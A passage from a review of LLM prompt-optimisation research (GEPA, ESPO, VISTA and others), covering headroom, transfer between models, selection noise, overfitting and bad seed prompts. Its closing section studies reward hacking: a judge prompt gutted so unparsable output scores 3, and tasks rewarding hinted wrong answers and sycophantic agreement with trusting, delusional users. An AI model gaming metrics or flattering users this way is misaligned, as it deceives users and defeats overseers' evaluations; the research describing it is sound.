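| Faulty reasoning | Sometimes |
| Calls that time out or crash | Only indirectly, for example by shortening the output |
| Missing knowledge | No, unless the prompt contains the missing facts |
| Too few output tokens | Only if a shorter answer would fit |

GEPA raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.2% to 90.8%. Giummarra and colleagues compared the results of the original and new prompts on each of the 250 test problems. Both prompts solved 209 of the problems, and both failed on 19. The new prompt solved 18 that the original had missed and missed 4 that the original had solved, a net gain of 14.

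In 6 of the 18, the old answer was already correct but in a notation that the scorer rejected, such as "106" where the reference had "106°". In the other 12, the model had used up its 4,096 output tokens without giving a final answer. The new prompt asked for only the boxed answer, and the model gave one. The audit found no case in which GEPA had corrected faulty mathematics, but it couldn't have found one among the 12 because none of the original reasoning survived.

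The second model in that study, Qwen3.8-27B, gained more on the same problems, rising from 82.8% to 90.4%. With the new prompt, it solved 22 problems it had previously got wrong and missed 3 it had previously got right. Each prompt had only one timeout, so missing responses don't explain the gain. On the 52 intermediate algebra problems, the score rose from 63.5% to 92.3%. Some of the improvement may come from better reasoning, but the new prompt also contained many formatting rules, and Giummarra and colleagues published no problem-by-problem audit for this model.

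An earlier attempt at the Qwen experiment shows how server failures can be mistaken for headroom. The server failed on 40 of the 250 problems under the original prompt and on 26 under GEPA's, and each failed call scored 0. GEPA's prompt scored 4.8 points higher, a gain of 12 problems, but it also had 14 fewer failures, which could account for the whole gain. The researchers ran the prompts one after the other, so a temporary server problem could have affected only one of them.

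A better prompt can have little to add when the model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. Yang and Li picked 90 problems from Humanity's Last Exam on which the model scored about 10%, to leave plenty of room for improvement. Six approaches, including GEPA, each solved 2 or 3 of 30 test problems. GEPA had written rules about chemical notation and when certain approximations in physics apply, but none of them helped on new problems.

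A test this small would miss a gain of several points. The follow-up on 100 problems compared GEPA with the unoptimised prompt and found a p-value of 0.219. The exact version of the test gives that value when only six answers change, five of them in the same direction, which fits a small effect or none. The result on GPQA-Diamond was similar, with five approaches scoring between 85.3% and 86.8% and GEPA accepting none of the 28 rewrites it tried.

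In the multi-hop pipelines, the system can search, so a missing fact is a retrieval failure that a better query may fix. On these exam questions, the model could not search for facts it lacked.

**Output limits.** When Yang and Li capped the output at 150 tokens, the score fell to 0.15, and all six approaches stayed at the scorer's minimum. They conclude that no prompt can make up for truncated output. The MATH-500 audit shows that this is too strong, since 12 of the 18 repaired answers had originally hit a limit. The results differ because a MATH-500 solution normally fits easily into 4,096 tokens if the model doesn't ramble, whereas a reasoning model may not reach its answer in 150.

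Whether a search finds headroom also depends on what it can write. On a financial-analysis task with qwen3.8-flash, neither Yang and Li's own optimiser, which chooses among fixed prompt components, nor GEPA, which can write any text, found an improvement. With gpt-6 as the task model, GEPA raised the score from 0.70 to 0.89, though the same prompt scored 0.84 when Yang and Li tested it again. About 0.035 of the gain came from a passage that copied the scorer's rules into the prompt. ESPO, which also writes free text but applies a stricter check before adopting a rewrite, found no improvement on the same task with gpt-6.

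Yang and Li present this as a gain that structured search had missed. But they excluded their structured-search results for gpt-6 on this task, because the provider had silently sent some of the calls to another model. The clean comparison is between GEPA and ESPO, and it shows that one optimiser can find headroom where another finds none.

### Whether headroom shrinks as models improve

Zhang and colleagues expect headroom to shrink. Developers now train models to reason step by step, use tools and follow output formats, which optimisers used to teach through the prompt.

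Results on HotpotQA with the passages supplied give some support for this. In the experiment by Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, GPT-4.1 needed an optimised prompt to reach between 64% and 68%. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a newer reasoning model, scored 67.2% with a one-line prompt and 68.0% with GEPA's version. With Qwen3.8-27B, GEPA returned the seed prompt. A careful hand-written prompt lowered both models' F1 by about 2 points. The two experiments used different questions and software, but the newer models seem to score roughly as well before optimisation as GPT-4.1 did after it.

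The results differ when the system has to search. Oved and colleagues scored the near-empty seed prompts on every model they used, so we can see the gain for each model. The table shows each model's seed score and the best average score from any GEPA prompt they tried on it. The second score is slightly inflated because it is the best of several.

| Model | HotpotQA | HoVer | IFBench | LiveBench-Math |
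|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 26.1 → 55.6 | 42.7 → 58.0 | 48.5 → 54.1 | 58.8 → 61.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.2 → 55.1 | 48.0 → 64.0 | 21.3 → 56.0 | 63.0 → 69.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.6 → 59.4 | 51.7 → 65.9 | 64.3 → 67.9 | 72.1 → 77.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.7 → 61.0 | 55.0 → 67.3 | 68.2 → 73.5 | 63.5 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 → 58.0 | 49.7 → 64.2 | 63.6 → 67.7 | 76.4 → 76.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.1 → 59.1 | 40.7 → 70.3 | 73.1 → 71.2 | 73.9 → 81.3 |

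All six models gained at least 10 points on both multi-hop tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest seed score on HotpotQA and gained the most, 34.6 points. Oved and colleagues attribute the low score to the model's reluctance to give a bare short answer, so this capable model had more headroom because its default answer style scored badly. HoVer scores only retrieval, so answer style can't explain the gains of 12 to 30 points there. Better search instructions still help current models when the seed prompt contains almost none.

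Gains from prompt optimisation are small on LiveBench-Math, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gains half a point. On IFBench, the change in score ranges from a gain of nearly 35 points with Haiku to a loss with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored higher with the seed prompt than with any optimised one.

### Chess puzzles

A benchmark on which the best models already score 90% gives little evidence of whether a better prompt would help. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses chess puzzles because they are easy to score and still hard to solve. The model gets a position as text with a list of the legal moves, and it solves the puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution. The paper uses half of the 1,118 puzzles for optimisation and half for testing.

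Lesort and colleagues tried six optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2, and ran three searches for almost every combination of optimiser and model. Every search started from the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solves 55% of the puzzles itself, wrote the new prompts. An asterisk marks gains that passed the paper's significance test.

| Model | Puzzles solved before (%) | Best optimiser (%) | Gain | Tokens written per move |
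|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8 | 5.9 | +0.1 | 12 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | +2.0* | picks from the list |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | +2.0* | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | +0.7 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | +1.8* | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 33.9 | +7.6* | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | none better | 0 | 1,529 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.7 | +0.8 | 8,227 |

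The gains from prompt optimisation don't rise or fall steadily with the model's strength. GPT-4o Mini solves 6% of the puzzles, and none of six optimisers improved that score, so a low score doesn't show that a better prompt would help. Flash Lite, the mid-strength model, gained the most and overtook two models that had started ahead of it.

Luna and Muse Spark, the two top models that did not improve, both reason at length before every move. Advice such as looking at checks and captures first may add nothing to what they already do. That can't be the whole explanation, since Haiku and GPT-4o Mini answer immediately and didn't gain significantly either. Optimisation also did harm in one case, where a method that only adds worked examples lowered Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%.

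Lesort and colleagues ran about 40 tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, so one or two of the 14 results marked with asterisks as significant are probably due to chance. A gain of 2 points is also only 11 more puzzles solved. Flash Lite's gain is much more likely to be real, because four of the six optimisers raised its score by at least 6 points.

### Moving a prompt to another model

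Zhang and colleagues report a complete reversal between two models. HelpSteer2 had headroom on Haiku, but only one method in six gained there on Amazon's Nova Lite. On Feedback-Bench, one method gained on Haiku and four on Nova Lite, but the best gain on Nova Lite was 1.5 points, too small to count under their own pre-test. The HelpSteer2 result is more convincing. Nova Lite, the cheaper model, scored higher than Haiku on that task before optimisation, 70.7 against 68.0, as one would expect if Haiku was losing points through its default format.

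From this they conclude that an optimised prompt goes out of date sooner than the model it was written for. But they ran a separate search for each model and never tested one model's prompt on the other, so their data can't show whether an old prompt still works.

Other experiments did carry prompts over from one model to another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's scores by an average of 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimised for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Two thirds of the 9.0-point gain came from the two multi-hop tasks, HotpotQA and HoVer. On HotpotQA the Qwen prompts gained 27.7 points, against 31.0 for GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts, and on HoVer they scored higher, 54.7% against 51.7%. On the AIME problems they achieved only a third of the gain from GPT-4.1 Mini's own prompts.

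Oved and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale. In 36 of 48 comparisons, a prompt optimised on a cheap model did at least as well on a more expensive model as the prompt optimised for that model. In the worst case, it scored about 6% lower. The choice of reflection model made a large difference. On IFBench, the prompts GEPA produced with a weak and a strong reflection model scored about the same on the cheap model, 41.2% and 40.2%, but 39.5% and 54.6% on Haiku.

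Three other studies found less benefit from moving prompts between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts among 11 models on a test of whether one text follows from another, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts written for DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 as well, but by less, and a few did worse than the original prompt. In the chess experiment, 31 of 49 transfers raised the score and 16 lowered it. The prompt behind Flash Lite's large gain hurt five of the seven other models, while Jev's prompt helped all seven and took DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, higher than any optimiser had reached by working on DeepSeek directly.

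Differences in the type of headroom probably explain much of the disagreement. Some prompts add task rules, such as that HotpotQA answers must be short or that the second query should name whatever the first search found. Any model that doesn't already follow these rules will gain from them. A prompt that corrects one model's particular mistakes helps other models less. The text-comparison test asks for a simple label, so there are probably few task rules left for a prompt to add.

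A team that changes models can reasonably keep its old prompt as a candidate. It should still score the seed prompt on the new model first, which takes one pass over the validation set. On IFBench with Gemini 3.5 Flash, that pass would have shown that it was best to keep the seed prompt unchanged.

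## Selection noise, overfitting and poor starting prompts

An optimiser can return a prompt that is worse than the one it started with, even when the task leaves plenty of room for improvement. It ranks candidates by their scores on a limited number of questions, and those scores are partly luck. It also learns from only a few failures and starts from whatever prompt the user supplies.

### The luckiest of 100 equal prompts

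Suppose an agent would answer 60% of all questions of some kind correctly. Its score on a sample of n questions will vary around 60%, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n), where p = 0.6.

On 20 questions this comes to 11 points, and on 300 questions to 2.8 points.

Suppose an optimiser writes 100 candidate prompts, all of which would score 60% in the long run, and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean, so the winner's score will be about 27 points too high on 20 questions and about 7 points too high on 300. The table gives the size of this overestimate.

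| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10 equal candidates | Best of 100 equal candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 | 17 | 27 |
| 50 | 6.9 | 11 | 17 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 8 | 12 |
| 300 | 2.8 | 4 | 7 |

The normal distribution is an approximation, since scores on 20 questions can only move in steps of 5 points. An exact calculation gives 26 points instead of 27. The assumption that the scores are independent matters more. Candidates are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same hard ones, so their scores are correlated. If any two candidates' scores have correlation ρ, the illusion is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the 27 points become 19 and the 7 points become 5.

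When several prompts are equally good, picking the luckiest one only inflates the reported score. Selection lowers real accuracy when the candidates are worse than the seed prompt and one replaces it by chance. If the seed would score 60% in the long run and all 100 candidates only 50%, the best candidate would score about 78% on 20 questions and replace the seed, lowering long-run accuracy by 10 points. On 300 questions the best candidate would score about 57%, and the optimiser would usually keep the seed.

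Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that it arises whenever researchers compare several alternatives on the same labelled data, even if they train no model.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured selection noise in MIPROv2 with validation sets of 16 items. The unoptimised program's validation score was between 30 points too low and 7 points too high on one task, and between 8 points too low and 17 too high on another. Three of ten searches with 16 items returned the unoptimised program. In each, six to nine candidates tied for the best score and MIPROv2 kept the first.

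Larger validation sets reduce the problem but do not remove it. In the HotpotQA search by Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA could accept at most 21 children, so with 300 validation questions the formula gives an illusory gain of about 5 points. Random choices during a search add more variation. In the GEPA merging experiments, they moved HotpotQA test scores by 4 to 5 points from one search to the next.

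### Thirty arithmetic problems

An optimiser can also overfit by collecting advice that helps on the training questions but misleads the model on others. *MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports a large loss of this kind on GSM8K-Hard, a set of 82 arithmetic word problems that each take three or four operations. Singh optimised on 30 problems and tested on 50, with GPT-4o Mini as the task model, and ran each optimiser five times. Singh's own optimiser, also called MAGE, adds a memory of earlier searches and two other components to GEPA's loop.

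| Prompt | Average test score (%) |
|---|---|
| Seed prompt | 62.4 |
| Generic step-by-step prompt, no search | 68.0 |
| Hand-written prompt for maths, no search | 70.0 |
| GEPA | 34.0 |
| MAGE | 46.4 |

Singh attributes GEPA's loss to the small training set of 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3% of the training score. If most failures are of one kind, the reflection model writes a narrow strategy for that kind. The search also had no separate validation set, so it used the same problems to learn from failures and to choose the winning prompt.

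Some of Singh's other figures don't fit this account. In the one search with published training scores, the seed solved 33.3% of the training problems and GEPA's final prompt solved 40.0%, a gain of two problems. A badly overfitted prompt should do much better on its training problems than on new ones, but 40.0% is close to the 34.0% test average. The seed's scores differ much more, at 33.3% in training and 62.4% on the test. Elsewhere Singh gives the seed's accuracy with this model as about 33%, so the search and the final test of the seed may have used different conditions. If so, GEPA may have changed accuracy very little. On a logic benchmark with the same split, GEPA averaged 79.2%, the same as the seed.

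The result for the fixed prompts is more reliable. Both beat every optimiser that started from the plain seed, without any search. MIPROv2 started from a step-by-step prompt at 71.1% and ended at 68.9%, but with standard deviations of 8 and 11 points, the difference is too small to show whether optimisation helped or hurt.

"Think step by step" helps on most arithmetic problems, so anyone can write a strong prompt for them. A generic prompt is less likely to be enough in a multi-hop pipeline, where the starting prompts lack more specific advice. The risk from a small training set probably carries over to multi-hop pipelines, since MULTILOOP's prompt-only edits, learned from ten research questions, also ended below the starting score.

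Short searches can generalise well. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports a MATH-500 search with DeepSeek V4 Flash in which the first rewrite raised validation accuracy from 85.9% to 86.8% and the second raised it to 91.9%. The total gain was 6 points on validation and 5.6 points on the test set. This was a single search, and its winning prompt was two rewrites away from a one-line seed.

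### A seed with its fields in the wrong order

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, traced another arithmetic failure to the starting prompt. They tested GEPA on GSM8K with what they describe as its official seed, which asks for a JSON reply with the final answer in a field before the working. Because a language model writes its output in order, it has to give the answer before working it out. With this seed, GEPA lowered accuracy from 23.81% to 13.50%, while a well-formed seed scores about 85%.

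Over seven rounds, the reflection model proposed reasonable advice about arithmetic, which was to work step by step, verify each calculation, break the problem into parts, and finally explain the reasoning before giving the answer. But it never swapped the answer and reasoning fields. Liu, Xia and colleagues categorised the causes of failure that the reflection model proposed, and field order was never among them, whether the model was Qwen3 8B or GPT-4o Mini.

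They describe four limitations of reflective optimisers:

- *Seed trap*: the search inherits the structure of the seed, and no step in the loop checks whether that structure is sound.
- *Attribution blind spot*: the reflection model proposes only causes that it already considers plausible. A weaker model considers fewer of them.
- *Trajectory opacity*: GEPA records whether a rewrite raised the score, but not which fault the rewrite addressed. The search can alternate between two conflicting ideas without any sign that it has tried them before.
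- *Transfer fragility*: a strong model may do well despite a defect in its prompt, and the defect then shows only when a team moves the prompt to a weaker model.

The proposed remedy, VISTA, separates diagnosis from rewriting. One model proposes several causes for the failures and labels most of them from a list of known failure types, each with a suggested fix. A second model writes one new prompt per cause, and VISTA tests all of them on the same small batch. The best one goes on to the validation set if it beats its parent. VISTA stores the label and the gain, and the first model reads this history in later rounds. VISTA also abandons the current prompt with a fixed probability, runs the task model on a training question with a blank prompt, and builds a new prompt from the raw output. Starting from the defective seed, VISTA reached 87.57%.

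The remedy depends on the quality of its list. Liu, Xia and colleagues compiled the list from representative failures, and researchers who have already found a field-order fault are likely to include that fault. The restart may also have been enough by itself, because a blank prompt has no field order to carry over.

GEPA keeps the seed prompt in its pool, so the fall to 13.50% should happen only if the validation scores wrongly ranked a prompt 10 points worse above the seed.

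A similar fault could occur in a multi-hop pipeline, for instance if a prompt told the query module to write its query before working out what the summary lacks. The seed prompts of the HotpotQA pipeline contain no such instruction, so an optimiser that starts from them does not have to remove one.

### Deliberately bad seeds

Optimisers can sometimes recover from a poor starting prompt. In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) started every optimiser from a prompt chosen for its low score. On PUPA, the privacy task, the prompt instructed the model to refuse to answer. Each of the seven tasks had 70 training, 30 validation and 500 test examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the task model and the reflection model. The last two columns give prompt lengths in characters.

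| Task | Bad seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA | ESPO | GEPA length | ESPO length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment | 37.6 | 74.4 | 68.6 | 74.8 | 1,279 | 774 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 23.2 | 86.6 | 89.6 | 94.5 | 1,163 | 766 |
| GSM8K | 32.6 | 37.2 | 96.8 | 96.8 | 660 | 660 |
| HotpotQA | 25.8 | 14.2 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 2,845 | 1,008 |
| ScoNe (inference with negation) | 49.0 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 1,948 | 1,124 |
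| HoVer | 48.0 | 47.8 | 53.6 | 62.4 | 2,736 | 1,934 |
| PUPA | 1.6 | 1.6 | 58.8 | 60.0 | 2,518 | 765 |
| Average | 31.1 | 44.0 | 70.9 | 74.7 | 1,878 | 1,004 |

GEPA recovered from most of these seeds, and almost completely from an arithmetic one. MIPROv2 did not recover on five of the seven tasks, and on HotpotQA it ended 12 points below the seed. The reflection model can identify an instruction to refuse from the refusals in the output. An instruction to answer before working is harder to identify, because the wrong sum it produces looks like an ordinary arithmetic error.

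HotpotQA and HoVer are multi-hop datasets, but these rows don't test an agent's search because Liu, Tang and colleagues list tool use as outside their scope. They also score HoVer on the verdict instead of retrieval, so guessing would get about half right.

### Prompt bloat and ESPO's remedy

GEPA's prompts in that experiment were on average 1.9 times as long as ESPO's and scored 3.8 points lower. Liu, Tang and colleagues call the growth prompt bloat, since each rewrite tends to add rules and caveats and rarely removes any. They suggest three causes:

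- GEPA's reflection model sees only a few random errors per round. By their estimate it needs about 15 rounds to see every type of error with 95% probability, and meanwhile it writes overlapping rules for symptoms.
- GEPA has a single way of writing new prompts. When that way fails on some type of error, the reflection model compensates with more rules.
- A validation set of about 30 examples can't reliably rank ten candidates, so a long prompt may win by luck. By the formula above, the best of ten equal candidates at 60% would look 14 points too good.

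To address the first cause, ESPO collects all the training errors under the current prompt and has the reflection model group them into three to seven patterns. To address the second, it writes candidate prompts in four ways, by fixing the causes of the errors, merging redundant rules without adding length, softening rules that apply too often, or adding facts from the examples. It then combines and refines the best candidates over two rounds, leaving at most ten.

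For the third cause, ESPO uses the *bootstrap*. It draws 30 examples at random from the 30 validation examples, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and notes which candidate scores best on them. It does this 20 times and keeps the candidate with the most wins, choosing the shorter prompt in a tie.

The bootstrap step is the least convincing part. Resampling 30 examples adds no information, so a prompt that happens to suit those 30 will also score best on most of the resamples. On the tweet task, moving from one resample to 20 raised the score from 73.8% to 74.8%, well within the 3.8-point margin of error, though it also shortened the prompt from 1,214 to 774 characters.

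The tests of separate components are also too noisy to rank them. GEPA scored 68.6% on the tweet task. Full diagnosis alone raised that by 2.0 points, the bootstrap alone raised it by 3.6, and the four ways of writing prompts alone lowered it by 1.2. All three together raised it by 6.2. What looks like the same version without the bootstrap scored 70.6% in one experiment and 73.8% in another.

Prompt length itself seems to do little harm to accuracy. Liu, Tang and colleagues also ran GEPA with a limit on prompt length and an instruction to write compactly. This made the prompts 38% shorter, but the average score only rose from 70.91% to 71.00%, and the HotpotQA score fell by 4.2 points. A length limit shortens the prompt without distinguishing the rules that matter from those that don't. Longer prompts do cost more money, because the agent reads the whole prompt at every step.

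On HotpotQA with three other task models (Gemma 3 12B, Mistral 14B and Qwen3 32B), GEPA's prompts scored 4 to 11 points below the seed prompt. All three prompts are 2,845 characters long, and so is the one GEPA wrote for Sonnet 4.5. Four separate searches are unlikely to produce prompts of the same length, so the scores probably come from reusing Sonnet's prompt on weaker models, although Liu, Tang and colleagues describe a fresh search for each model. ESPO's prompts beat the seed prompt on these three models by less than 3 points.

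### Which edits go with gains and losses

In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) studied individual edits. They collected 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2 searches across five models and eleven benchmarks, and recorded how much accuracy changed within each pair. GPT-4o rated each prompt on twelve features, such as how much irrelevant material it contained. Gong and Wen also searched the added text for four kinds of phrase.

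For each feature they compared edits that increased it with edits that didn't. A plain comparison would be unfair, because optimisers may add warnings mostly to prompts that are already struggling. They therefore gave each edit the weight

w = (share of all edits of the same type) / (estimated chance of that type, given the earlier prompt),

where the type is simply whether the feature increased. The chance depends on things like the earlier prompt's length and its headroom. Edits that were unlikely for their prompt count for more, which makes the two groups more alike. The effect is the difference between the weighted average gains.

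The table gives the differences in percentage points. An asterisk marks the four that survived a correction for making many comparisons at once.

| Kind of edit | Maths | Logic | Sequential | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-instructions ("make sure to", "do not") | −10.3* | −2.5 | −0.5 | −4.4 |
| Calls for brevity or simplicity | 0.0 | −8.3* | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Redundant or irrelevant material | −2.1 | −2.3 | −6.0* | −2.7 |
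| Prompts to monitor one's own reasoning | −2.9 | +1.9 | +6.2* | −1.9 |

The sequential tasks are mechanical, such as joining the last letters of several words. The multi-hop column covers StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, and questions about dates. Neither involves a search, and none of the multi-hop results were significant after correction. Longer prompts were associated with lower multi-hop scores in the main data (−6.0) and, more weakly, in 17,708 further pairs from TextGrad and GEPA (−1.4). This is at best weak evidence that prompt bloat hurts multi-hop reasoning.

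A simpler explanation for the largest effect is that the mathematics benchmarks started at 97% on average, so scores had far more room to fall than to rise. Gong and Wen found only a weak link between room for improvement and gain across all tasks. But most of the loss came from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points across 64 pairs, compared with −1.9 points across 14 pairs for GSM8K.

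Gong and Wen present the results as associations, because optimisers usually change several things at once and the weights can only adjust for what the researchers recorded. The logic result is still a useful warning. A rule to keep the answer short helped on HotpotQA, but a general call for brevity may also shorten the reasoning, which would explain a loss on logic puzzles.

### Testing on topics the optimiser never saw

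An optimiser that reads training examples can copy their answers into the prompt. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, GEPA wrote lessons for named tasks that included exact file paths and literal error messages. Such lessons are useless on any other task, but they would raise scores on a test set that overlaps with the training tasks.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, designed an experiment to separate copied answers from general improvement. Their system has an orchestrator and a researcher, which searches a fixed collection of documents, and together they write a report with citations. GPT-5.4 ran the agents, and GPT-5.5 was GEPA's reflection model. This is the closest of these studies to multi-hop work, though its tasks are cited reports and the score is mainly about citations:

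R = answer gate × weighted sum of four citation scores.

The gate is 0 if the answer is wrong. The citation scores measure whether each link exists, whether the source is about the claim, whether it supports the claim, and whether the numbering is correct. Language models judge most of this.

Lumer and colleagues divided the tasks by source article, so no topic appears in more than one set. The training and validation sets had 24 tasks each, and the test set had 500, on 254 topics. They ran the search three times. The search they describe in detail used 240 runs of the agent.

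| Search | Gain on validation | Gain on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.202 | +0.079 |
| 2 | +0.290 | +0.130 |
| 3 | +0.147 | +0.112 |

Every search produced a real gain on new topics, averaging 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains measured in validation were 30% to 160% larger. In the first search, the score on new topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781, with higher scores on 287 tasks and lower scores on 147.

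Copied answers didn't improve scores, so they don't explain the gap. In the first search's winning prompts, lists of training questions with their answers took up 52% of the orchestrator's words and 39% of the researcher's. Lumer and colleagues tested the prompts on the same 24 training questions, where such lists should help most, and the gain was only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. On 96 new questions about the training topics, the gain was 0.071 for topics with copied answers and 0.154 for the others. Some entries in the lists didn't match the reference answers.

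Selection noise explains the gap better. Rewards varied between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of 0.06. The first search had seven candidates. If all were equally good, the best validation score would be about 0.08 too high on average. The winner scored 0.874 on validation, 0.093 higher than its 0.781 on new topics. The seed happened to score 0.030 lower on validation than on new topics, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

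*P^2O* (2026), which trains weights and prompts together on mathematics, argues that GEPA's prompts can't have gained by memorising answers, partly because every rewrite also had to improve the score on 300 held-out problems. That argument is sound for the score, but the deep-research experiment shows that a rewrite can pass selection because it contains a useful rule, even if it also adds useless lists to the prompt. Lumer and colleagues found copied answers in the first accepted rewrite and in every one after it.

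The useful rules were general ones, such as putting the answer first, attaching one citation to each claim, and checking that the cited page supports it. Lumer and colleagues removed the copied answers from the winning prompt and tested the remainder on 100 new tasks. The shortened prompt kept 0.047 of the full prompt's gain of 0.083, but neither the 0.047 nor the remaining 0.036 was statistically significant. They call the shortened prompt a hand-written recipe and conclude that a person could have captured most of the improvement. But it is the optimiser's text with parts deleted, so a person would first have had to think of the rules.

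They also changed the feedback that GEPA received. The gain on 120 new tasks was 0.075 with a separate comment on each citation score, but −0.021 with only a single number, which is within the margin of error of zero. Averaging three scores for each run made the results more consistent between searches but did not increase the gain. Each version had only two searches, so small differences between versions mean little. The lists of missing articles that GEPA uses on the multi-hop tasks are also detailed feedback.

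### Starting system, trace length and batch size

Nie and colleagues tested three of the set-up choices they blame for the low uptake of these methods: what the optimiser starts from, how much of each trace it sees, and how many runs it sees at once. None of their tasks is multi-hop retrieval.

One test of starting points had an optimiser write programs for two public machine-learning contests, one on predicting house prices and the other on predicting the fates of passengers on a fictional spaceship. The optimiser began with either a single function or several separate ones. The best of five house-price programs beat 75.6% of contest entries when it started from the single function and 54.6% when it started from the separate ones. On the spaceship task, the separate functions did better, beating 86.6% of entries against 72.7% for the single function. But the average accuracies on that task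 were almost identical, 79.65% and 79.69%, so the gap in contest rank comes from comparing the best runs.

The comparison of trace lengths used an optimiser that wrote programs to play Atari games. It revised a program after either a single move or a longer stretch of play. Each method did better in four of the eight games.

In the batch-size comparison, the optimiser revised a prompt and the code that extracts the answer, using one, three or five examples per update. One example gave the best test score on three of eight reasoning tasks, three examples on another three, and five on the remaining two. With larger batches, the score often rose faster at first and then levelled off.

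Nie and colleagues then varied all three in one experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote the harness of an agent that does command-line tasks. They tried 18 combinations and scored each on 15 test tasks. Scores ranged from 33% to 80%, and they concluded that performance is sensitive to every choice.

The winning combination's lead may be mostly luck. The 18 scores average 53% with a standard deviation of 11 points, and with 15 tasks chance alone would give up to 13. If all 18 combinations were equally good, the best would still score about 77% by luck, close to the winner's 80%. Nie and colleagues measured the effect of each choice by changing it in the winning combination, which makes every change look like a large loss. The same combination scored 27% on a second benchmark, where the best score was 40%.

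A follow-up experiment used 50 or more test tasks and asked how to divide a limited amount of reading. If the optimiser sees B runs and up to L steps of each, the number of tokens is roughly

C ≈ c_code + B(c_task + c_step × L),

where c_code is the size of the system's code, c_task is the fixed text for each task and c_step is the length of one step. On the command-line tasks, a good choice was to show about two thirds of c_task / c_step steps, which came to 8. Nie and colleagues applied the same fraction to software-engineering tasks, where it came to 51 steps. Averaged over five budgets, the resulting scores were within 0.3 points of the best tested setting. Always showing the longest traces fell short by 2.9 points, and always using the largest batch by 3.1. In the opposite direction the rule did less well, falling 3.8 points short, though it still beat both alternatives.

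In the two-search HotpotQA pipeline, a whole trace is only a few short passages and module outputs, so GEPA can easily fit three complete traces in the reflection model's context window. This is harder for research agents whose runs take a hundred steps or more, where a few complete traces could fill the window.

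## Prompts that exploit the metric

A prompt that exploits a flaw in the metric can keep its higher score on new examples, unlike an overfitted prompt. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means raising a score by a route the task's designer didn't intend. Prompt optimisation stores the trick in the prompt, where a person can read it, rather than in the model's weights, as reinforcement learning does.

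Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an optimiser that revised a prompt telling a language model how to rate code from 1 to 5. The optimiser kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder, and the model then returned text that the scoring program couldn't parse, so the program recorded every rating as 3. These 3s were closer to the reference ratings than the model's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser adopted the prompt. Testing on more code probably wouldn't have exposed the problem, because a constant 3 would do about as well there.

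Let S be a prompt's average score on the examples used in the search, T its average on new examples, and Q the average that a perfect scorer would give on those new examples. Then

S − Q = (S − T) + (T − Q).

The difference S − T comes from overfitting and selection noise, and a test set measures it. T − Q is the metric's own error, which a test set can't reveal if the same metric scores the test. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore treats new inputs and a second, independent evaluator as separate safeguards.

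It can be hard to tell a hack from a legitimate gain. The short-answer rules that optimisers learn for exact match on HotpotQA raise T more than Q, but they do little harm. FAPO's rule that the model must always answer is more doubtful, because exact match scores both a wrong guess and "I don't know" as 0, while most users would rather be told that the model doesn't know.

### Three tasks with a known loophole

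In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) built three tasks with flawed scoring and optimised for those scores, both with GEPA and with reinforcement learning.

- **Hinted questions.** These are multiple-choice exam questions, half of which contain a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a user's opinion. On those the scorer rewards the hinted answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** A simulated user asks whether a delusional idea is true. Notes on past conversations show whether this user trusts AI uncritically. The scorer rewards agreement with trusting users and a sensible, grounded reply to sceptical ones.
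- **Word chain.** The model links two words through common phrases, then has to list reasons why each link might be invalid. A language model grades the whole reply, so honest self-criticism can lower the score.

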